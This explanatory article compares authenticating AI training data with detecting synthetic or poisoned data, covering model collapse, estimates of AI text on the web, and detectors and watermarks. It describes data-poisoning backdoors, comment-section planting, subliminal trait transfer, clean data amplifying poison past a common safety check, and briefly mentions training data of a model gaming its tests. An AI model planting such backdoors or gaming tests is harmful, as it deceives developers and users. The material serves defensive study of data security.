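# Authenticating Trusted Data Instead of Detecting Synthetic or Poisoned Data in AI Pipelines

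## What does it mean to authenticate data instead of detecting bad data?

AI models learn from data that their developers mostly did not write. The developer of a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word across an enormous body of writing, takes most of that writing from the public web, licenses some, and pays people for a smaller part. Some of what comes in is material the developer would throw out on learning what it was. Another model may have written it, or somebody may have planted it to change how the finished model behaves. Contamination is the presence of such items in a dataset. (Many AI developers use the word for something else, as Burden, Chiodo and colleagues point out in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*: test questions that have slipped into the training data.)

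Developers have two ways to keep contamination out of their data, detection and authentication. Detection means judging from an item's content whether it is synthetic (produced by a model) or poisoned (planted to alter a model). Authentication means establishing where an item came from, whether anyone has changed it, or whether a person made it, using evidence other than how the content looks, such as a digital signature or a reliably dated archive copy.

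### Where data enters an AI system

The largest source of data is the web crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The developer trains a base model on the results, though no staff could read more than a small fraction of them. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a much smaller set of worked examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human ratings. People score or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards what they preferred. Burden and colleagues describe this as mostly paid work, though companies with many users also collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from them and may use these to train later models. Test sets are collections of questions with known answers, which the developer keeps apart from training to measure what the model can do.

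A bad item does very different damage at different stages of the pipeline. In a crawl it is one of a vast number of items, but one wrong answer in the key to a test set of a few hundred questions distorts every score computed with that key. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, reports different acceptance thresholds for training data and for the validation data that teams hold back for checking. Security agencies want protection at every stage. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends digitally signing the datasets used for training, fine-tuning and RLHF, and holding user feedback to the same security standards as training data.

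### Accidental and deliberate contamination

Most synthetic text gets into training data by accident, when people publish it online and crawlers collect it with everything else. Scientific American's *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models* described model-written text on hundreds of websites, including CNET and Gizmodo. Synthetic data can also come from paid workers. The blogger Matt Rickard noted in *The Low-Background Steel of AI* (June 2023) that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, were already using language models to do their tasks. A developer who pays for human labels there may therefore get a model's labels instead. The usual worry is model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety in models that developers train repeatedly on model output.

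Data poisoning is deliberate, and an attacker may not need much poisoned data. ScienceAlert reported a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic in which 250 malicious files among millions were enough to poison a model. Someone who posts a model-written recipe usually has no reason to hide it from AI developers, but a poisoner does, and can try drafts against any public detector until one gets through.

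Synthetic and poisoned data overlap only in part. A person can write poisoned data by hand, and developers include plenty of synthetic data on purpose. One engineer in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* trusted computer-generated depth measurements over real outdoor ones, because the real estimates were unreliable and the synthetic scenes were exact by construction. Whether an item counts as contamination therefore depends on what the dataset's users meant to include.

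### One document, two policies

In computer security, a denylist blocks listed items and admits everything else, while an allowlist admits only listed items, a rule known as default-deny. (Older sources write "blacklist" and "whitelist".) *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US standards institute NIST, adds a "graylist" for items not yet established as benign or malicious. Both policies admit items known to be good and refuse those known to be bad, but a denylist also admits unknown items, which make up nearly everything on the web, while an allowlist refuses them.

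Suppose in 2024 a gardener posts an article about pruning apple trees on her small website, and an AI developer's crawler fetches it. Under the admit-by-default policy, the developer's software first checks her site against a list of known spam sites and finds no match. A detector then scores the text for signs of machine authorship or tampering. If the score stays under the developer's threshold, the article goes into the training set. If the gardener writes in the even, tidy style of a chatbot, the score may exceed the threshold, and the developer loses a good article.

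Under default-deny, the software accepts an article only with proof, either a signature from a publisher on the allowlist or a copy of the page in an archive that the developer trusts. Her website has neither, so the software excludes the article without assessing its quality.

Suppose a model wrote the article for a site that exists to sell advertising. The detector may or may not catch it. The allowlist rejects it for the same reason as before, and nobody has to determine whether a model wrote it. But if a gardening magazine on the allowlist bought the same text from a careless freelancer, the allowlist would accept it because it carries the magazine's signature.

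A detector's false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of unwanted items that it misses. For an allowlist, coverage is the share of acceptable items that carry the required proof, and leakage is the share of unwanted items that the list admits. The developer loses good data when coverage is low or the false-positive rate is high, and lets in bad data when leakage or the false-negative rate is high. The fraction of the finished dataset that is bad also depends on how common bad items were among the incoming data.

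*From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) compares the policies on a small scale, for chest X-rays arriving at a medical dataset. Its registry records separately whether the image is technically sound, what a classifier predicts about its origin, and whether outside evidence supports the claim that it came from a real examination. A rule based on that outside evidence rejected every unsupported claim of a clinical origin and still admitted synthetic images whose suppliers had declared them synthetic. Adding image-based screening reduced the number of genuine, verified examinations admitted from four out of four to two out of four. Four X-rays are too few to establish an error rate, but they illustrate how any check added to an allowlist, such as a detector, can reject good items whose origin has already been verified.

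The same work tested what happens when records lose their verification fields while moving between repositories. A permissive import program silently marked the stripped records as trusted. A stricter program, which compared each file's hash (a short code computed from its contents) with the recorded one, left them marked "unknown". A default-deny policy therefore offers little protection if the import software treats records with missing fields as trusted.

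The choice of default is separate from the choice of evidence. A developer can test content and still reject data by default. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) describes such a test, which uses an image generator to try to recreate a given picture. If the copy is close, anybody with that generator could have made the original, so the method does not certify it. Only a picture that the generator fails to recreate scores as likely authentic. The paper acknowledges that a more capable generator may reproduce an authentic picture exactly, so content alone cannot establish whether a picture is authentic. An unaltered picture that passes this year may therefore fail next year.

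Certification can also depend on detection. NSA and its partners advise buyers to consider requiring formal certification that a supplier's data is free from *known* compromised material. Such a certificate attests to a denylist check, so it covers only what the supplier knew to look for.

Refusing an item under default-deny also doesn't establish that the item is synthetic or poisoned. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) makes a similar point about media in general, that proof of origin can raise confidence in content that has it, even where it cannot label content that lacks it. The gardener's article lacks such proof, as does most of what people have written online.

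### Four properties that "authentic" can mean

An allowlist requires proof, but writers on the subject conflate four things that might be proved: that a human made the item, that it comes from a known source, that nobody has altered it since a given date, and that somebody has checked it and found it correct. An item can have any one of these properties without the other three. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a short guide to tracking the origin and history of data, repeats a single list of methods for validating documents that includes digital signatures, authorship attribution, watermarks, forgery detection and content analysis, although these methods establish quite different things.

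Data written by a person can still be false, have an unknown author, or have been altered since it was written. For example, someone might post on an anonymous forum the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and others might reword it as they copy it elsewhere.

Knowing where data came from does not establish that a human wrote it, that it is unchanged, or that it is correct. For example, a well-known technology site could publish a model-written explainer about compound interest with a calculation error, then quietly rewrite two paragraphs the following week without fixing the error. Readers would still know which site the page came from.

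An item can be unaltered and have no other merit. For example, a spam program might have generated a page of gibberish in 2019 and posted it from a throwaway address, and an archive might have saved the page that year and recorded its hash. If the hash still matches today, not a single character has changed since the archive saved the page.

Data can also be correct even if its source can't be verified and someone has altered it. A student finds a worked solution to an equation on an unsigned web page. A model wrote it, and somebody has since changed the notation, but the answer holds when she substitutes it back into the equation. For a mathematics test set, that check may be all the developer needs.

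Current tools mostly establish the middle two properties. Content Credentials, for example, are signed records of origin that cameras and editing programs can attach to media files. According to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation law, the standard behind them verifies which device or tool produced a file and that nobody has modified it since, but not whether a human made it unaided or whether it is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a simple way around them. A user has a chatbot write a text, then retypes it by hand in an editor that supports the standard. The resulting file carries valid records that indicate human authorship.

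In this case, the proof covered the editor and the file, but a reader took it to cover the author. Nobody tampered with anything, and the cryptography worked. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the developer's goal. A developer worried about model collapse wants data of human origin and has just admitted a synthetic item. But if the worry is that an intruder altered a licensed dataset in transit, the signature provides the intended protection.

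### Where the idea comes from

In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, the security engineer Marcus Ranum (2005) argued for listing what is good instead of what is bad. His top two dumb ideas were "Default Permit" and "Enumerating Badness". He wrote that people could reasonably examine and block each well-known way to break into a network when there were only about fifteen. By his estimate, the bad began to far outnumber the good around 1992, but people kept trying to list the bad. A typical antivirus package in 2005 recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about thirty legitimate programs on his own machine, so he thought it made more sense to track those programs.

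For an online banking project, he persuaded the client to configure its equipment with a complete list of correctly formed web addresses and to divert every other request to a locked-down server, whether or not it resembled a known attack. The objection he heard most from executives was that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every program in use. He replied that a chief technology officer who doesn't know what the technology is doing has a bigger problem.

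Bruce Schneier (2011), in *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting*, one half of a published exchange with Ranum, thought the choice between an allowlist and a denylist depended on the setting. An office door uses an allowlist because few people should come in, while a casino uses a denylist because nearly everyone may. Schneier put general-purpose computers closer to the casino, since people run such varied software on them, and warned that whoever keeps an allowlist gains power over everyone who depends on it. In the comments on the essay, a reader, Kurt Wismer, pointed out that a similar argument wrongly compared all the malware appearing worldwide with the programs one person installs.

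That flaw matters a great deal for AI. Ranum's argument works because the list of good things is short and its owner already knows it. This is true of a test set of a few thousand questions or a panel of paid raters, but not of a web crawl. A developer crawling the web wants as much of the world's good writing as possible, including the gardener's, and would need a list of it on the scale of the web.

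The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 prompted another comparison, between text written before it and "low-background" steel. Steelmaking passes air through molten metal, and after the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945, that air carried radioactive fallout. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore sought out older steel, some of it from the German fleet scuttled at Scapa Flow. Rajiv Pant (2025), in *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel*, traces the comparison to several people at about the same time, including the programmer Kyle McDonald, who suggested on 5 December 2022 that future AI might need training data from before that year.

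Accepting only text from before 2022 is in effect an allowlist with one rule, the date. The rule is easy to apply and lets in little synthetic text. Burden and colleagues describe datasets that companies collected before 2022 as nearly guaranteed to be uncontaminated. They also warn that anyone can change the date stamp on a web page. The rule therefore requires proof that a trustworthy party held a copy at the time, which gives the companies that did hold copies an advantage over every newcomer.

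Pant also describes limits to the comparison with steel. A Geiger counter can settle whether a piece of steel is contaminated, but no instrument can do that for a paragraph. People also still write new text, whereas nobody could keep making steel with pre-1945 air. A rule that accepts only data from before a cutoff date therefore excludes all new human writing and any account of later events. An early date is evidence of human origin but of little else, so older data can still be poisoned or wrong.

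In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in July 2024, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues argued that developers must preserve access to original data and keep finding new data that no language model generated. This requires distinguishing model-generated data from other data, and they called it unclear how anyone could track model output at scale. Their only suggestion was that the companies that build and deploy models share the information needed to determine where a text came from. Otherwise, they expected newer models to become harder to train without data crawled from the web before language models spread, or direct access to human data at scale.

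Sharing records of model output falls between authentication and detection. The records would count as authentication because they would identify synthetic text by its origin rather than its style. But a developer would use them as a denylist, so synthetic text from any company that kept no records would pass.

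## How much harm do synthetic and poisoned data do?

Whether a developer needs records of where text came from depends on how much synthetic and poisoned data is in circulation and how much of it a model can train on without harm. Synthetic text is now so common on the web that a large crawl is bound to contain some. The damage it does depends mostly on its share of the training data and on whether the developer keeps older human data. In the main poisoning experiments, however, a few hundred documents did as much damage in a large dataset as in a small one.

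### How much of the web is synthetic?

For the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran 490,000 English-language web pages through a detector called Open Pangram. The pages came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web that many developers use for training, with 10,000 taken from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. The detector flagged 10% of the July 2026 pages as written or substantially edited by AI. Many pages in any crawl are older than ChatGPT, so the team also looked only at pages dated after its release, and the detector flagged 35% of those. But only 10–15% of pages carry a date, and Pew warns in its methodology that these are not a random subset of the web.

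Two other estimates cover only new material. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled websites published between 2022 and 2025 from the Internet Archive. By mid-2025, their detector classed about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a 2026 study by the marketing agency Graphite, averaged the results of three detectors on 55,400 English articles. It estimated that about 50% of new articles are mainly AI-written, a share that has been roughly flat since early 2025. The higher figure is unsurprising because Graphite counted only articles and listicles, which companies publish in bulk to attract search traffic.

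The largest study is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, published in October by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026). They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for the detectors' known rates of false positives and false negatives. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, and that the share has been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly twice the earlier rate. Among English pages, the share is 32.8%.

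The 32.8% estimate is more than three times Pew's 10%, though both came from the same archive, a month apart, and partly from the same detector. Some of the gap may arise because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Only 58% of captured pages across their whole archive qualified. If Pew's sample included all the excluded pages and the detector flagged none of them, the comparable figure would fall from 32.8% to about 19%. The rest of the gap would have to come from the correction for missed text, the weighting of the sample and the threshold for flagging a page.

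All four estimates rely on detectors, which make mistakes. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages even in crawls from before ChatGPT. The estimates also count web pages, whereas a developer needs to know the share of synthetic words in a finished training set, after filtering for quality and removing duplicates.

An allowlist of the web's most central sites would still let in some AI text. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many well-connected domains link to them. In the top group, about 900 domains such as Wikimedia, WordPress.org and the European Union's site, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least connected group. The share was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .gov and .edu domains. Some of the pages containing AI text will be human writing edited with a chatbot, which not every developer would want to exclude.

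According to The Decoder's *researchers find ai text is making the internet more uniform*, Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about AI text's effect on the web and found statistical support for two: the range of meanings narrows, and the tone becomes more positive. Their abstract, which Marginal Revolution (2026) reprinted, reports no statistically significant evidence of lower factual accuracy.

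### Model collapse in a bell curve

A narrowing range is also the first symptom of model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues studied by training each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. The simplest example replaces the language model with a bell curve, or Gaussian, which is defined by only its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean).

Suppose adult heights in a country have a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance is 100 cm².

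1. Measure 100 people and fit a bell curve to their heights, using their average and their average squared distance from it.
2. Draw 100 random heights from that curve and throw away the real measurements.
3. Fit a second curve to the 100 random heights, draw 100 new heights from it, and repeat.

Each fit loses a little of the spread. The average of a sample always sits in the middle of whichever points came up, so the points lie slightly closer to it than to the true mean. With n points, the fitted variance is on average smaller than the true one by a factor of 1 − 1/n, and the next curve starts from the smaller value. After t generations:

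expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations, averaged over many runs. A few runs that keep unusually high variance raise that average, and a typical run ends nearer 13%.

Extreme values disappear first. In the original population, about one person in 740 is taller than two metres, so a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of containing nobody that tall. Once the standard deviation has fallen to 6 cm, with the mean unchanged, only about one person in 3.5 million is that tall. But the mean also shifts a little with every sample, so the narrowed curve probably ends up in the wrong place. On average, the variance the curve loses equals the variance these shifts add to the mean.

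Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, proves that this kind of refitting is certain to cause collapse unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the modeller keeps the old data. Similarly, a rare word that doesn't appear in one generation's sample gets a probability of zero and can never return. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe how a model in a closed loop of this kind ends up producing a single outcome for ever, with each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equal to its original probability.

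The bell curve shows only the error due to finite samples, one of three sources of error that Xie and Hu list. The others are that the type of model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and that training may not find the best fit. With a million measurements per generation instead of 100, sampling error alone would take nearly 700,000 generations to halve the variance. For a model trained on trillions of words, sampling error does little harm on common subjects. It does more harm on rare facts, because a fact that appears on five web pages has in effect a sample size of five.

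### Keeping the old data

Throwing away the real measurements in step 2 is an extreme assumption, since AI companies don't delete their old datasets. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) lists that paper among theoretical results in which mixing clean and synthetic data reduces collapse, for methods from linear regression to simple classifiers.

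The bell curve shows why. Suppose the modeller fits the second curve to the 100 people's heights plus 100 draws from the first curve, the third to those 200 heights plus 100 draws from the second, and so on. New draws make up a smaller and smaller part of the pool, so the k-th fit loses only 1/(n × k²) of the variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so with n = 100 the total loss stays below 1.7% after any number of fits.

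A third option is to discard old data but include a few newly measured people each time. The same arithmetic gives these results:

| Data for each new curve | Expected variance left after 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 draws from the last curve | 37% | 0% |
| 99 draws and 1 new person | 68% | 66% |
| 90 draws and 10 new people | 95% | 95% |
| Everything so far, plus 100 draws from the last curve | 98% | 98% |

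By generation 100, the accumulating modeller has 10,000 heights, of which only the first 100 came from people. The human share is 1%, as in the second row, but the damage is far smaller. Part of the advantage comes from having more data. The rest comes from the early synthetic heights, which the modeller drew from curves that were still nearly right. So even when contamination is accidental, the damage depends on the age of the synthetic data as well as its share.

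A developer who keeps old datasets needs storage but doesn't have to know which items are synthetic. Old datasets go out of date, though, and adding fresh human data requires knowing that a human produced it. Authentication could help with this, and the developer would only have to authenticate enough data to make up the human share.

### How much human data is enough?

Theorists' answers to this look incompatible. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data fully replace real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that small fixed proportions of real data are not enough. The second row of the table is consistent with both, since with one real person in every hundred, the variance never reaches zero but still falls by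 a third.

Dohmatob and colleagues named a harsher result "strong model collapse". According to Ott, a training set that is only 0.1% synthetic can cause it. "Collapse" here means that adding more data eventually stops making the model better, which is milder than the collapse in the bell curve example.

This can happen if the synthetic data are consistently wrong. Suppose one height in a thousand comes from a faulty model that makes everybody 10 cm too tall. The average then comes out 0.01 cm too high, no matter how many heights the modeller collects. With 10,000 measurements, random error is ten times larger, so nobody would notice. At a million measurements the two errors are equal, and beyond that further measurements bring little improvement. The harm in this example is permanent but tiny. Large models trained on a lot of data would reach such a limit first, and Xie and Hu do report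 that larger models tend to amplify collapse.

Marchi and colleagues looked for a ratio of human to synthetic data that would guarantee stability. Their model is a list of possible outputs with a probability for each, and it changes over time like this:

rate of change of θ = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε

Here θ stands for the model's current probabilities and θ₀ for the human ones. τ(θ) is what the model generates at a given temperature, a setting that makes output more or less predictable. μ is the number of human items per synthetic item, and ε is training error. The term with μ pulls the model back towards human data.

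The theorem shows that the model will settle near a stable point if μ is large enough, but the required μ is higher than earlier theory implied. If the temperature is 1 and the rarest output has a probability of one in a thousand, the formula gives more than two million human items per synthetic one. No developer could supply that, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary. At a temperature of 1, the model generates exactly its own probabilities, so τ(θ) − θ vanishes. What remains is a steady pull towards the human distribution at any ratio above zero, disturbed only by training error. The figure of two million therefore comes from the method of proof. The more practical lesson is that at temperatures below 1, a model overproduces its most likely outputs, and human data then have to counteract that bias as well as training error.

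Wu and colleagues asked where a model's data ultimately come from, rather than how much of it is human. They drew models and natural data sources as points, with an arrow from each point to any model that learns from it. A model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does any model that keeps learning from it, even one that also has a good source. But a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as that other model is based on reliable data. Developers already rely on this in distillation, where they train a small model on a larger one's answers. If this account is right, a record of which model produced a text would be more informative than knowing only that the text is synthetic.

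Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether the old data are kept, whether the errors in synthetic data cancel out or all point the same way, and whether "collapse" means ruin or just a limit on improvement. The most pessimistic theorems assume conditions that a developer with a good archive can avoid.

Fewer studies measure how damage grows with the share of bad data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with a controlled fraction of the text corrupted and compared each with an otherwise identical model trained on clean text. They studied general quality rather than hidden behaviour. The loss of quality on clean text followed a power law, C × ε^a, where ε is now the corrupted share. Simple theory predicts a = 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent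 was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length.

A low exponent would make partial cleaning less effective. In a simplified model that the same paper solves exactly, the exponent can be as low as one half for some kinds of data. At that exponent, removing 99% of the corrupted text would remove only 90% of the damage.

### Poison works by number

Until recently, researchers assumed that poisoned data would be diluted in the same way, so an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, large models would be safe in practice, because even 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

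Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mostly gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. This backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

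The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In fine-tuning, too, varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the dilution. The attack may also benefit from the trigger never appearing in clean documents, because the model doesn't learn from them to respond to it differently.

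The famous figure of 250 applies only to one simple behaviour, in models much smaller than today's best. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model's language. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behaviour. In a single run, 2,500 poisoned documents left only a weak trace of it, but that trace survived later training on clean data. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore probably rises with the difficulty of the behaviour.

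An attacker also has to get documents into the dataset. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages and ran it through common data-cleaning steps. They estimate that about 0.13% of attempts would get text into the training data, because most pages have no comment section and ordinary quality filters remove much of the rest. This makes the attack much more expensive, but posting comments is cheap and can be automated, so Graf and colleagues still consider the attack feasible.

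The two papers disagree about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the effect after instruction tuning. One planted a hidden action and the other a slight preference between two companies, and neither tested a model above 4 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether size makes the models people use now more or less vulnerable.

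### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, can pass a trait from one model to another through data with no visible sign of it. Other poison normally has some visible content, even if it is hard to find. According to Xie and Hu's summary, the researchers gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate data unrelated to owls. They filtered the output for format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on it, and the copy became fond of owls too. The effect also appeared when the data was code or written-out reasoning, but not when the two models came from different base models.

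That condition suggests how traits pass to students. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) treats a trait as a direction in the model's internal activity, which researchers can add while the model is running to bring out the trait. Adding that direction also shifts the model's choice of numbers very slightly. A student with the same internals can imitate those numbers most easily by moving in the same direction, so it picks up the trait too. For a student with different internals, that is not the easiest way to imitate the numbers. Traits that did not appear when researchers added their directions, such as a liking for raccoons or giraffes, also failed to pass to students.

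Later work has weakened the condition but not overturned it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a Qwen model told to love cats. After training on them, another copy of that Qwen model named cats in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama model, from a different family, did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had a single run, although smaller tests showed the same gap. The paper also cites a study in which a trait passed between families through ordinary prose, so using a different base model does not guarantee safety.

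A developer who fine-tunes an openly available model on data that somebody else generated with the same model meets the condition, and this must be common. Reading the data won't reveal the problem. A reliable record of which model generated the data would show that the risk exists, but not whether that model had an unwanted trait, and the supplier might not know either.

### When clean data make poison stronger

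Adding clean data can make poisoned data more harmful, even when the number of poisoned examples stays the same. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on those lists never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 ordinary lists, written without the instruction, for users with other names or no name, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

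Their explanation is that if every training example involves both number lists and Michael, the student can't tell which of the two goes with German. In their simple mathematical account, training then favours linking German to the number-list task, and little of it shows up in conversation. From clean lists without Michael, the student can learn that number lists alone don't go with German, which leaves the name as the cue.

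The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. One dataset contained examples of a model gaming its tests, each with an explicit instruction to do so. After training on those examples alone, a student given the same instruction produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, about as often as an untrained model. The rate rose to 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the data. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier that had never learned from another model.

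This is consistent with the 250-document result, since Clarke and colleagues also found that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however many clean ones surround them. It does undermine a common safety check, in which a developer trains a small model on a supplier's dataset and looks for odd behavior. The dataset can pass that check and still create a backdoor after the developer mixes it with clean data from elsewhere.

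### Shares and counts

The harm from accidental contamination depends mainly on its share of the data, while the harm from poisoning depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same filter can therefore work very well against accidental contamination and be useless against poisoning.

Suppose a filter removes 99% of unwanted items and leaves everything else alone. If 24% of the incoming pages are synthetic, about 0.3% of the filtered set will be synthetic. Model collapse is then a minor concern for a developer who also keeps older human data. Now suppose an attacker gets 25,000 poisoned documents into the same crawl. The filter leaves 250 of them, which was enough for the attack to succeed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Filtering forces the attacker to plant a hundred times as many documents, which may well deter some attackers, but it doesn't make the dataset safe.

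The same difference affects inspection. A developer who can judge individual pages reasonably well can estimate the synthetic share of a crawl to within a few percentage points by examining a thousand random pages. But if 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 260 million, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 1% chance of containing one.

There are exceptions for both poisoned and synthetic data. When poison is meant to make a model generally worse, like the corrupted text in Halder and colleagues' experiments, the harm depends on its share of the data. A small amount of synthetic data can do disproportionate harm if it comes from a sibling model with an unwanted trait or ends up in a test's answer key.

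An allowlist has to meet the same standard, since 250 poisoned documents do as much damage with a valid signature as without one. The poisoned documents a detector misses may be scattered across thousands of unrelated sites, but those an allowlist admits are grouped by source, and a single approved site with an open comment section could supply all 250.

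## How well can synthetic and poisoned data be detected?

The best commercial detectors now roughly match the 99% filter imagined above on text that a chatbot wrote from a simple request, and they flag almost no human writing. They do much worse when a person and a chatbot wrote a page together, or when someone told the chatbot to imitate a particular writer. Poisoned data is even harder to detect because the attacker can choose how it looks.

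### Three ways to recognise machine text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so anybody with a model can measure how predictable a text is, usually as perplexity. Suppose a reference model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the sentence was as hard to predict as a series of choices among four equally likely words. Chatbots favour probable words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Human writing also varies more from one sentence to the next, a property that detector makers call burstiness.

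Plenty of human writing, such as tenancy agreements, is also predictable, so researchers have refined the score. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main versions. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and checks whether they make it less probable under the reference model. They usually do for machine text, because its original wording was already close to the most probable, while changes to human text can raise or lower its probability. Binoculars compares perplexity under two closely related models, which corrects for subjects that make any text look surprising.

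These scores can be computed without help from whoever made the text, but they work best when the reference model resembles the one that wrote it. As Fortune (2025) points out, a detector's user may need to know which AI tools someone could plausibly have used and whether it is possible to run them.

To build a trained classifier, developers collect many texts labelled "human" or "machine" and adjust a model until it can tell them apart, without deciding in advance which features matter. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the company Pangram builds its detector this way and repeatedly retrains it on the human texts that are hardest to tell from machine text. A classifier needs sample output from the models it has to recognise. Anyone can get this output by using the models, but developers have to repeat the work for each new model.

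A watermark requires the cooperation of the model's maker. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that many word choices hardly matter, such as "overcast" or "grey" for a cold day. A random number normally decides them, but with watermarking, a secret key and the preceding few words do. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether they follow it.

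In a simplified version of the watermark, suppose the model is equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey". The key and the preceding words determine a number between 0 and 1 for each word, and the model writes the word with the higher number. Over many such choices, the chosen words' numbers average two thirds, compared with one half in text from any other source. About 27 choices are enough to catch 80% of watermarked passages while wrongly flagging 1% of others. Where only one word will do, as in the answer to a sum, that word adds no evidence.

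A watermark identifies synthetic text by its origin, as would the shared records of model output that Shumailov and colleagues suggested. But a developer can use a watermark only as a denylist, to exclude text that carries it.

### Why many people thought detection was impossible

OpenAI withdrew its AI detector in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate. Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* reports that school administrators concluded that if OpenAI couldn't do it, probably nobody could. Pangram has a product to sell, but many researchers at the time were just as pessimistic.

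One argument against detection rests on a theorem. For any detector, the share of machine texts it catches minus the share of human texts it wrongly flags cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two kinds of writing. This distance ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The argument is that as language models learn to write more like people, the distance will shrink towards zero and every detector will end up guessing.

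The theorem is correct, but the distance has not shrunk as they expected. AI companies train chatbots to give helpful, tidy answers rather than to reproduce the full range of human writing, and this training leaves habits. Anthropic mentions two that detection companies can look for: often correcting one description with another, and overusing the word "quietly".

Longer passages are also easier to classify, so a detector can easily separate two kinds of writing even when their individual sentences are nearly indistinguishable. Suppose some habit of phrasing appears in 60% of a chatbot's sentences and 40% of people's. A guess based on one sentence is wrong 40% of the time. If the sentences are independent, a guess based on the majority of 25 sentences is wrong 15% of the time, and one based on the majority of 101 sentences is wrong about 2% of the time.

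By August 2026, *Nature* was running a report headed "AI-detection tools have made huge leaps forward".

### What recent tests found

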